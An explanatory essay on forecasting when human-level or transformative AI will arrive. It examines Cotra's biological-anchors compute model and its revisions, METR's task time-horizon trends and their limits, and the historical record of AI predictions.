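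A forecaster who starts from Davidson's central figure of 20 per cent and ends at 80 per cent has raised the odds of AGI by 2100 from 1/4 to 4, or sixteenfold. To justify that increase, the forecaster needs evidence about AI itself that is sixteen times as likely to appear if AGI will arrive by 2100 as if it will not.

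## Extrapolating computing power

The best-known attempt to find such evidence starts from the growth of computing power. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, asked when a developer could afford enough computation to train a transformative model. This is a single model whose many copies would amount to transformative AI.

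Her model compares the compute needed to train transformative AI, which falls as methods improve, with the compute a developer can afford, which rises as budgets grow and chips get cheaper. Both are measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations). Her model estimates the chance of transformative AI by a given year as the chance that developers can afford enough compute by then.

### How much computation training might take

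Nobody knows how much computation is enough, so Cotra based her estimates on biology. She put the brain's computation at about 10^15 FLOP per second, drawing on work by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith. He estimated that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons), each passing on a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second. He thought 10^15 FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match what the brain does, given the right software. Cotra assumed that an artificial model would need ten times as much, because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's.

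Cotra's lowest anchor is the amount of computation a brain does while a person grows up and learns. At about 10^15 FLOP per second, that comes to 10^24 FLOP over 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds. But AI systems need far more experience than people do. GPT-3 was trained on roughly a hundred lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, trained for 10,000 lifetimes. Cotra therefore raised the figure a thousandfold. She also gave less weight to amounts that companies could already afford in 2020, since somebody would probably have built a transformative model if those amounts were enough. This moved the median to about 10^28 FLOP.

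The largest anchor is all the computation done by animal brains since neurons evolved. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor did about as much computation as a nematode worm, 10^4 FLOP per second, and that 10^21 of them were alive at any time for 10^16 seconds. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^41 FLOP.

For most of the anchors in between, she used a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

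F is the computation per second of experience, about 10^16 FLOP. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. K × P^α is the number of training samples needed, each one horizon long, and it grows with the number of adjustable parameters, P. The constants K and α come from experiments on existing models. A program that predicts the next word gets feedback within a second, while one that learns to run a company might wait months. Cotra was most uncertain about H. Her median for medium horizons, 3 × 10^34 FLOP, corresponds to about 10^14 samples of eight hours each.

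| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Learning somewhat like a child's, but much less efficient | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but slow feedback | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
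| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within weeks to years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | A search as wasteful as natural selection | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Even evolution's total is too little | Not estimated | 10% |

Cotra chose the weights by judgement, but she had reasons for them. She doubted the genome anchor, for example, because a mouse's genome is about as big as a human's. If the anchor were right, about $2 million would have been enough to train a model that learns new video games in minutes, and nobody had managed that. In the last row, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

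### What developers can afford

Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040. After that, spending could rise to 1 per cent of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She chose this limit by comparison with the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7 per cent of one year's American GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6 per cent over its four peak years.

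She expected the computation that a dollar buys to double every 2.5 years, up to a limit of 10^24 FLOP. She also expected better methods to halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a limit that, for the medium-horizon anchor, was a thousandfold saving by 2100.

The table follows that anchor, using slightly simplified versions of these figures. Multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents, so in 2025 a budget of 10^9 dollars at 10^17.6 FLOP per dollar buys 10^26.6 FLOP.

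| Year | Budget in dollars | FLOP per dollar | FLOP affordable | FLOP needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10^9.0 | 10^17.6 | 10^26.6 | 10^33.7 |
| 2035 | 10^10.3 | 10^18.8 | 10^29.1 | 10^32.2 |
| 2045 | 10^11.7 | 10^20.0 | 10^31.7 | 10^31.5 |
| 2055 | 10^11.8 | 10^21.2 | 10^33.0 | 10^31.5 |

A gap of seven powers of ten in 2025 closes in about twenty years. Cheaper computation and bigger budgets close roughly five of the seven, and better methods close the other two.

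### The results for 2050 and 2100

Cotra made the same comparison for every anchor, using a wide range of possible requirements around each median. This gave a probability of about 8 per cent that developers could afford enough computation by 2030, 46 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. Of the remaining 22 per cent, 10 points come from the "none of these" row and 12 from cases in which an anchor is right but the true requirement is at the high end of its range.

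Transformative AI could arrive later or earlier than the date when enough computation becomes affordable. Cotra thought her model overstated the chance of its arriving in the first few years, because data, testing or regulation could delay it. For dates such as 2075 she thought the model understated the chance, because by then researchers would probably have found "an entirely different path" that it leaves out. She also assumed that transformative AI can't arrive this century if it needs more computation than evolution used, which lowers the probability for 2100.

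Other omissions raise the estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* notes that the model ignores outside events that could hamper development. The 78 per cent is therefore more comparable to Samotsvety's conditional forecast than to LEAP's overall one. It also concerns an easier target than HLMI, because machines that only assist human workers could transform the world.

Forecasts from the 2022 tournament can be used to test how much the trends matter. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' predictions about spending, prices and efficiency into Cotra's model and left her anchors and weights unchanged.

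| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Computation needed halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 | 78% | 61% |

The 61 per cent is not the superforecasters' own view. With their inputs the model gives 35 per cent by 2070, but they gave 3.8 per cent when the institute asked them directly about explosive growth by that year. Their spending forecast was also too low almost from the start, as at least one training run by 2023 had cost more than they expected for 2024.

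### Cotra's revisions

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median year for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2050 to 60 per cent. One reason was that she had underestimated by nearly a factor of ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. She had used public rental rates for a chip that was being replaced, while big companies paid less and used newer chips closer to full capacity. She had also pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, but now thought that automating most AI research might be enough to be transformative, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest.

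She has since shortened her timelines further. In a later exchange with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, she gave a milestone well short of transformative AI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2028 and a 50 per cent chance by 2031 or 2032. In early 2026, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence) that her January forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

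These revisions mostly concern the date. Between 2020 and 2022 her median moved ten years earlier, but her probability for 2050 rose by only about ten points, partly because the target was easier.

### The model against the record

In 2025, John Crox checked the model's inputs against data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. He focused on Davidson's 2023 version, which added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also applies his results to Cotra's original version.

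| Growth per year | Roughly what the models expected | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of methods | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| The two combined | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra's forecast, made before the boom in data centres, came close on spending and the price of computation. If training compute grew 3.6-fold a year from the roughly 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020, it reached about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026. Her forecast allowed for 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025.

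Her large error was in estimating how quickly methods become more efficient. She relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, and said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as the one in that study. Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's version and got AGI in 2030 instead of 2043.

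For forecasts to 2100, how far efficiency can improve matters more than how fast it improves. Tripling efficiency every year for six years cuts the computation needed by a factor of 729. Cotra had allowed for a reduction of only a thousandfold by 2100 in her medium-horizon anchor, so developers may have achieved in six years most of the improvement she allowed for eighty. Either her limit was too low, which would raise the probability of transformative AI by 2100, or progress on language models overstates progress towards transformative AI. Cotra had expected some overstatement, because researchers can optimise directly for a benchmark but not for a system that nobody has built.

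### Money, chips and power

Training budgets can't keep growing at the recent rate for long. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that the cost of training runs roughly tripled every year between 2009 and 2022. At that rate, the cost of a run would rise from $1 billion to $233 billion, about 1 per cent of American GDP in 2021, in just under five years. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) likewise predicted that growth in computation would start slowing in about four years.

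Revenue will partly determine when the slowdown comes, because investors will pay for larger training runs only if they expect a return. Forecasters have underestimated this revenue. Reviewing her predictions for 2025, also in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra found that she had been much too pessimistic about AI revenue. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* puts very rapid revenue growth first among the year's developments.

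Chips are a separate constraint. Teams in the tournament expected prices to fall more slowly because of physical limits on manufacturing and the risk of a war over Taiwan. Cotra thought her long-run price forecast was the estimate most likely to be "knowably mistaken", and trusted it only until about 2040. She hoped that new kinds of hardware, such as chips that compute with light, would eventually replace silicon.

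Cotra's model accounts for limits on electricity only indirectly, through the price of computation. At 5 × 10^11 useful operations per joule, roughly the efficiency of data centres in the mid-2020s, the 3 × 10^31 FLOP on the medium-horizon path would take about 17,000 terawatt-hours, more than half of what the world generates in a year. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost $850 billion, but the total budget in 2045 is about $470 billion. The path is therefore possible only if chips become many times more energy-efficient, or if methods improve by more than she allowed.

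### Does computation supply the algorithm?

A computer as fast as a brain would still need the software for a mind, which Chalmers in 2010 considered the main bottleneck. If nobody finds the right algorithm, cheap computation won't produce human-level AI.

Cotra's model accounts for software in its estimates of how much computation is needed. Open Philanthropy's account of Davidson's later version defines the requirement as the amount of computation with which experts in 2020 could have trained the system after two to five years of experiments. Doubts about software should therefore be reflected in the probabilities given to different estimates of that amount. Cotra put 80 per cent on the long-horizon anchor's estimate, or a smaller amount, being enough with the methods of 2020. She could see how someone might say one in three, but not much less.

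The forecast for 2100 is very sensitive to these weights. Her model gives transformative AI by 2100 in 78 of the 90 percentage points that she assigned to the six anchors. If the "none of these" row rises and the other weights shrink in proportion, the result changes as follows:

| Chance that even evolution's total is too little | Transformative AI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 10% (Cotra's choice) | 78% |
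| 25% (a figure she called defensible) | 65% |
| 50% (a figure she could not see how to defend) | 43% |

Going from Davidson's 20 per cent to Cotra's 78 per cent multiplies the odds by about 14, but by only three if the forecaster puts 50 per cent on "none of these". A forecaster can't use a graph of falling chip prices to choose a row.

Epoch AI notes that many of the methods behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computation to run them. *AI and Compute*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports that the newest leading model more often than not relies on a larger network and more powerful computers, with no conceptual advance. Since 2020, larger models have kept improving fairly predictably. That doesn't prove that the same approach will reach human level, but Chalmers's worry is much weaker now than it was in 2010.

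Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, also thinks that algorithms matter more than computation, but he concludes that transformative AI will probably arrive sooner than Cotra forecast. He expected new ideas to make the calculation irrelevant, much as nobody could build an aeroplane at any price in 1900 but many people could in 1920. He argued that if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one first. In Astral Codex Ten's judgement, no such change of method had happened by February 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that Yudkowsky offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Accepting Yudkowsky's argument would raise the probability of transformative AI by 2100.

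### Are the anchors relevant?

Engineers don't build AI by imitating worms, so the amount of computation in worm brains may be unrelated to the amount AI needs. The model's comparisons with animals are also hard to check. In 2020 it implied that the best AI systems should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, but mice can't be tested on tasks such as writing computer programs.

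In reply, Astral Codex Ten notes that removing the exotic anchors and keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's estimates, because the high and low anchors cancel out. Holden Karnofsky defends a more modest use of the anchors in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, arguing that they were meant to mark out a plausible range, not to identify a year.

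The upper end of the range matters most for forecasts to 2100, and the computation evolution used is a reasonable candidate for it. Training AlphaStar took less computation than Cotra estimates for one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the first creatures with neurons, which were tiny and jellyfish-like. Natural selection also used far larger populations than an efficient search would.

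Even so, the total could be too low. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a forum post, objects that anyone repeating evolution would have to simulate the animals' surroundings as well as their brains. A commenter replied that nobody will get anywhere near the evolution anchor, so the exact amount of computing power it requires matters only if AI takes a very long time. That answers the objection for 2040 but not for 2100, where much of the doubt comes from the anchors that require the most computing power. However, the evolution anchor has a weight of only 10 per cent, so correcting its estimate could lower the forecast by at most ten percentage points.

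David Roodman, who reviewed Cotra's draft in 2020, mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach (*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*). Cotra treats the anchors as rival hypotheses and mixes them, which produces a very wide range. If they are instead rough measurements of one quantity, the usual rule for combining measurements gives a much narrower range around the middle, making very early dates and dates after 2100 less likely.

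Some later forecasters still compare available computation with the amount required, but don't base the requirement on biology. The AI Futures Project uses the length of the coding tasks that models already complete to estimate how much computation an automated programmer needs.

### What a slowdown would change

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model amounts mostly to the assumption that computation will keep getting cheaper, because almost any method works with enough computation. This is a serious objection to the forecast for 2100. If prices stayed at the level that Cotra's original model gives for 2025, a budget of 1 per cent of GDP would buy about 10^30 FLOP in 2100. That covers the median requirement for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which have a combined weight of 25 per cent. With her 2022 correction, it would also cover the genome anchor, bringing the combined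 weight to 35 per cent.

Slower growth weakens the forecast much less than no growth would. The table shows roughly when developers could afford the median computing requirement of each of four anchors, assuming all the savings from better methods that Cotra allowed.

| Anchor | FLOP needed after savings | With Cotra's trends | With the superforecasters' trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 3 × 10^29 | 2037 | 2062 |
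| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^31 | 2045 | 2081 |
| Long horizon | 10^34 | 2063 | Shortly after 2100 |
| Evolution | 10^36 | 2078 | Well after 2100 |

The slower trends delay the medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, by 36 years, but not past 2100. Most of the lost probability comes from the two anchors that require the most computing power. In the full model, the median year moves from about 2052 to about 2090, but the chance by 2100 falls only from 78 to 61 per cent. With the superforecasters' most pessimistic inputs, in which spending doubles every 11 years and prices halve every 7.5, that chance falls to 31 per cent.

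A permanent halt would be far worse. If budgets and prices on Cotra's path froze in 2030, developers could afford about 10^28 FLOP in every later year. That would exceed the median requirement of only the lifetime anchor, unless methods kept improving beyond the limits she assumed, as the record since 2020 suggests they might.

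## Extrapolating measured abilities

Extra computing power brings human-level AI closer only if it makes AI systems more capable. Some forecasters therefore extrapolate what the systems can do, rather than inputs such as computing power. They most often use the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

### How the time horizon works

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt more than a hundred tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

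P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a skilled person time t, and β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model is as likely to succeed as to fail. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model's chance of success is 92 per cent on a one-hour task, 80 per cent on a three-hour task and 20 per cent on a 48-hour task. Its 80 per cent time horizon is therefore three hours.

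The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster than people. It also averages over uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The figures up to November 2026

GPT-2, released in 2019, could complete tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, according to Understanding AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6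 months. The earlier rates in the table are from Redwood Research.

| Period | Horizon doubles every | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| November 2026 update | About 110 days | 10 times |

The rate of growth is better established than the horizon of any one model. METR has struggled to find tasks hard enough for the newest systems. It estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, but Planned Obsolescence gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. The November update added much longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for these tasks are estimates.

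ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much such uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human completion times could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but at the current pace that equals only about four months of progress. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, but this possible bias remains untested.

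Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor may not raise its difficulty by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may have made some earlier progress look greater than it was. It can't explain the growth in 2026, because GPT-5's time horizon was already well past 30 minutes in 2025.

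### From five hours to a month of work

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. A month of work, counted as four 40-hour weeks, is 160 hours, so the horizon would have to double five times to reach that length. That would take 18 months at the recent pace and 35 months at the older one.

| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
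| November 2025 | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| September 2026, when Astra came out | 30 hours | 13 hours |
| Reaches 160 hours | May 2027 | October 2028 |

METR's estimate of about 40 hours for the newest models fits the faster path better, though it comes from a different set of tasks. *METR Time Horizons* attributes some of the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from automatic rewards. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation.

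For a forecast about 2100, the choice between the two columns hardly matters. Eleven more doublings would raise the horizon from 40 hours to about 80,000, the length of a forty-year career. That would take 3.3 years at the faster pace and 6.4 at the slower one. Even if the horizon doubled only once every five years, it would reach 80,000 hours in about 2081. The forecast depends much more on whether the trend continues at all and whether long software tasks are a good guide to other work.

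### How forecasters use the measure

In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked its panel to predict the longest 80 per cent horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview version of Mythos.

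The panel also forecast when a model would reach eight hours at 80 per cent success. The median year was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Growth from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight at the end of 2030 means one doubling every 39 months, more than five times slower than the long-run trend. Yet the median expert gave AGI an 80 per cent chance by 2100, so the experts' confidence evidently doesn't come from extending METR's trend.

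The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has relied on the trend much more. Its original model estimated when a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80 per cent horizon he thought necessary for this milestone from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

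In August the group began using company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers as alternative measures. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to replace programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be. This uncertainty seriously weakens any forecast that converts a time horizon into a date.

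A larger revision followed in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of such a large effect by then at less than 4 per cent. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, and give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

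The biggest influence on this change was a single report, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes as heavily redacted. Forecasts that shift this much because of one document are unreliable predictions of a specific year. The shift matters less for predictions about 2100, since the group already expected these milestones early in the century.

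### Software tasks are tidier than most work

METR's main tasks come with clear instructions, need no background knowledge of a project, and have results that a computer can check. Most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody can score automatically. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models had improved somewhat on the design task, where Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". But METR has too few tasks of this kind to establish a trend.

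Data from inside AI companies also suggest that horizons are shorter on real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed, unaided, about 46 per cent of the research tasks its staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50 per cent horizon of two or three hours on real work, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compared horizons at 80 per cent success. By Faisal's summary, these were about 16 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI and nine at Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times as high, respectively.

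A common reply is that messy work follows the same trend from a lower starting point. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, at different levels. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both horizons grew equally fast, the horizon on real work would lag by a year and a half at the recent doubling rate and by three years at the older one.

Naam disputes the assumption of equal growth, because the gap at OpenAI roughly tripled between June and October. But that is a short period, and some of the tasks staff assign may be impossible for anyone, which would lower a horizon that requires 80 per cent success. Even if he is right and the horizon for real work doubles only every two years, the 9.2 doublings from 16 minutes to 160 hours would have agents reliably completing month-long tasks in about 2045. His evidence is therefore a strong objection to forecasts for 2027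 but a weak one to forecasts for 2100, unless progress on messy work stops altogether.

### Exponentials and S-curves

Growth that looks exponential often turns out to be the first part of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens as it nears a ceiling. In the standard version, the logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached.

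The physicist Theodore Modis made this objection to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that technology would keep accelerating. Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, but argued that when one levels off, another takes over. Computing, for example, went from mechanical relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Modis replied that the overall trend must flatten too, because nothing in nature grows exponentially forever.

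Modis is surely right that growth can't continue for ever, but that doesn't show where it will level off. He once put the ceiling for internet use at 72 per cent, and use rose past it. His mistake illustrates a general problem with fitting S-curves. Early in the curve, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling, which is why METR doesn't fit an S-curve to its data.

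If time horizons could never exceed 1,000 hours, or about half a year of work, models with a 40-hour horizon would have reached only 4 per cent of the limit. The doubling time would have lengthened from 3.6 months to 3.75, and nobody could detect such a small change in METR's measurements. The trend so far is therefore compatible with a ceiling well below the length of a human career.

Kurzweil's reply doesn't remove that possibility, since a successor technology doesn't always appear. The speed record for a crewed jet aircraft has stood since 1976, after decades of rapid increases. But there was little demand for faster jets, whereas demand for more capable AI is enormous. A forecast of "never" would also require every method people might try to have a ceiling below human level. It's hard to believe that physics imposes such a ceiling, since the human brain exists, though any one method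 could still stall below human level.

### Diminishing returns to research

Progress can also slow because each improvement is harder to find than the last. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculates that doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The industry kept chips improving at a steady rate only by adding more people.

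AI progress may depend on growing effort in the same way, and computing budgets can't keep multiplying as they have. The table shows how long the eleven doublings from a 40-hour horizon to a career-length one would take if the first took 3.6 months and effort then stopped growing.

| Each doubling takes | Total time for eleven doublings | Finished in about |
|---|---|---|
| As long as the last | 3.3 years | 2030 |
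| 20% longer than the last | 9.6 years | 2036 |
| 50% longer than the last | 51 years | 2078 |
| Twice as long as the last | 614 years | 2640 |

Severe diminishing returns could push human-level AI past 2100, unlike a change in the doubling time. The last row assumes that effort stays flat while the difficulty doubles at every step. That is much harsher than the record so far, in which the doubling time has been getting shorter. AI systems that do research could also replace the extra people needed as the work gets harder, and if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, they have begun to do so. But they help least with work that takes judgement, such as choosing what to investigate, which is a large part of research.

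### Will current methods be enough?

Many AI researchers have doubted that the methods behind the trend can produce human-level AI. In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 per cent of respondents said scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Those answers predate the models that can do a week of programming and solve unfamiliar games. The gains in coding and mathematics came largely from reinforcement learning, which leading models already used when the AAAI published its report in March 2025, so anyone who thought those methods were close to exhausted was wrong. Doubts about open-ended work have held up better, because automatic rewards are hard to apply where success is slow to appear or hard to define. A sceptic about such work would have predicted the results on METR's judgement tasks,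 but not the improvement over the past year.

A researcher can also share the majority's doubts about current methods and still expect AGI this century. She might give current methods a 10 per cent chance of reaching AGI by 2100 and, if they fail, give some other method a 70 per cent chance. Her overall forecast would be 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.70, or 73 per cent. If progress in 2026 led her to raise the first figure to 30 per cent, her forecast would rise only to 79 per cent. The AAAI asked about only one route to AGI, so its 76 per cent doesn't conflict with LEAP's 80.

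### An earlier date or a lower chance of never

A forecaster might give human-level AI an 80 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, a 15 per cent chance of arriving later and a 5 per cent chance of never arriving. Rapid growth in time horizons is a good reason to move much of the 15 per cent to before 2100. It is a reason to lower the 5 per cent only if a barrier to human-level AI would probably have slowed progress by now.

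By Bayes's rule, the effect depends on how likely it is that such a barrier would already be visible:

| Chance that a barrier would have shown by now | Probability of a barrier, starting from 5% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 0.5% |

Which row applies depends on the barrier. The trend has refuted the view that AI systems would fail at any task longer than a few minutes. But a barrier that affects only open-ended judgement, or learning on the job over several years, would hardly show up in tests made of self-contained software tasks, so the trend barely changes the probability that such a barrier exists.

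Forecasters seem to distinguish between fixed-goal tasks and open-ended projects. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed by 2029. Neither group thought that AI beating people at day-long research tasks with fixed goals would change the likelihood much. But the superforecasters' median rose from 8 to 18 per cent if AI outperformed human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, while the experts' stayed at about 20. Success at such projects would also be better evidence against a lasting barrier than several more doublings on software tasks.

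## The forecasters' track record

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress in AI. Some of the field's founders expected human-level machines before 2000, while many careful forecasters in 2022 expected much less progress than researchers went on to make.

### Early dates that passed

The statistician I. J. Good made the best-known early forecast that failed. According to Chalmers, Good predicted that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, would exist by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original texts and found that Good kept changing his date.

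| Year of forecast | What Good expected |
|---|---|
| 1959 | A useful artificial brain in about 13 to 30 years, if it came within 100 years, which he thought likely |
| 1962 | Machines that take over the hardest scientific problems, in 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine before 2000, "more probable than not" |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years |

In 1962 Good expected to wait 16 years, and in 1970, 24 years. He forecast only that success by 2000 was more likely than not, so the missed forecast is weak evidence against his judgement. His 1959 claim about the next 100 years is still open.

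Other famous predictions were less bold than people remember. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. But he also expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings or dealing with others face to face, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant anything like HLMI. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

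Eliezer Yudkowsky's early forecast was a clearer failure. In a 1996 article, he extrapolated the growth of computer speed and predicted a "singularity", a runaway increase in machine intelligence, by 2021. Chalmers notes that by 2010 the article was labeled "obsolete" and Yudkowsky no longer endorsed the date or the argument. Two other forecasts on Chalmers's list are still open, and neither looks far-fetched in late 2026. The novelist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030.

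Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reduced 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive to a single year each and compared those from experts with those from non-experts. Of the 62 expert predictions, 34 per cent put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 39 per cent of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. Experts' dates often differed by fifty years.

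Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. They attributed the poor results to a lack of feedback. Experts learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, but someone who predicts AI in twenty years has to wait decades to find out. They concluded that people should be much less certain about any date for human-level AI. Their analysis doesn't test whether AI will eventually arrive, because it covers only people who named a date.

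### What most researchers expected in 1972

People who publish predictions may be unusually optimistic. A better guide to ordinary opinion is a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie reported after 1972. According to Muehlhauser, 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent in more than 50.

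Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, say that most people in the same poll expected to wait 50 years or more. The two descriptions differ because the form seems to have had only five options, one of them 50 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, suggests that some people who would have said 35 may have rounded up. The poll's methods are also obscure. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it isn't clear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

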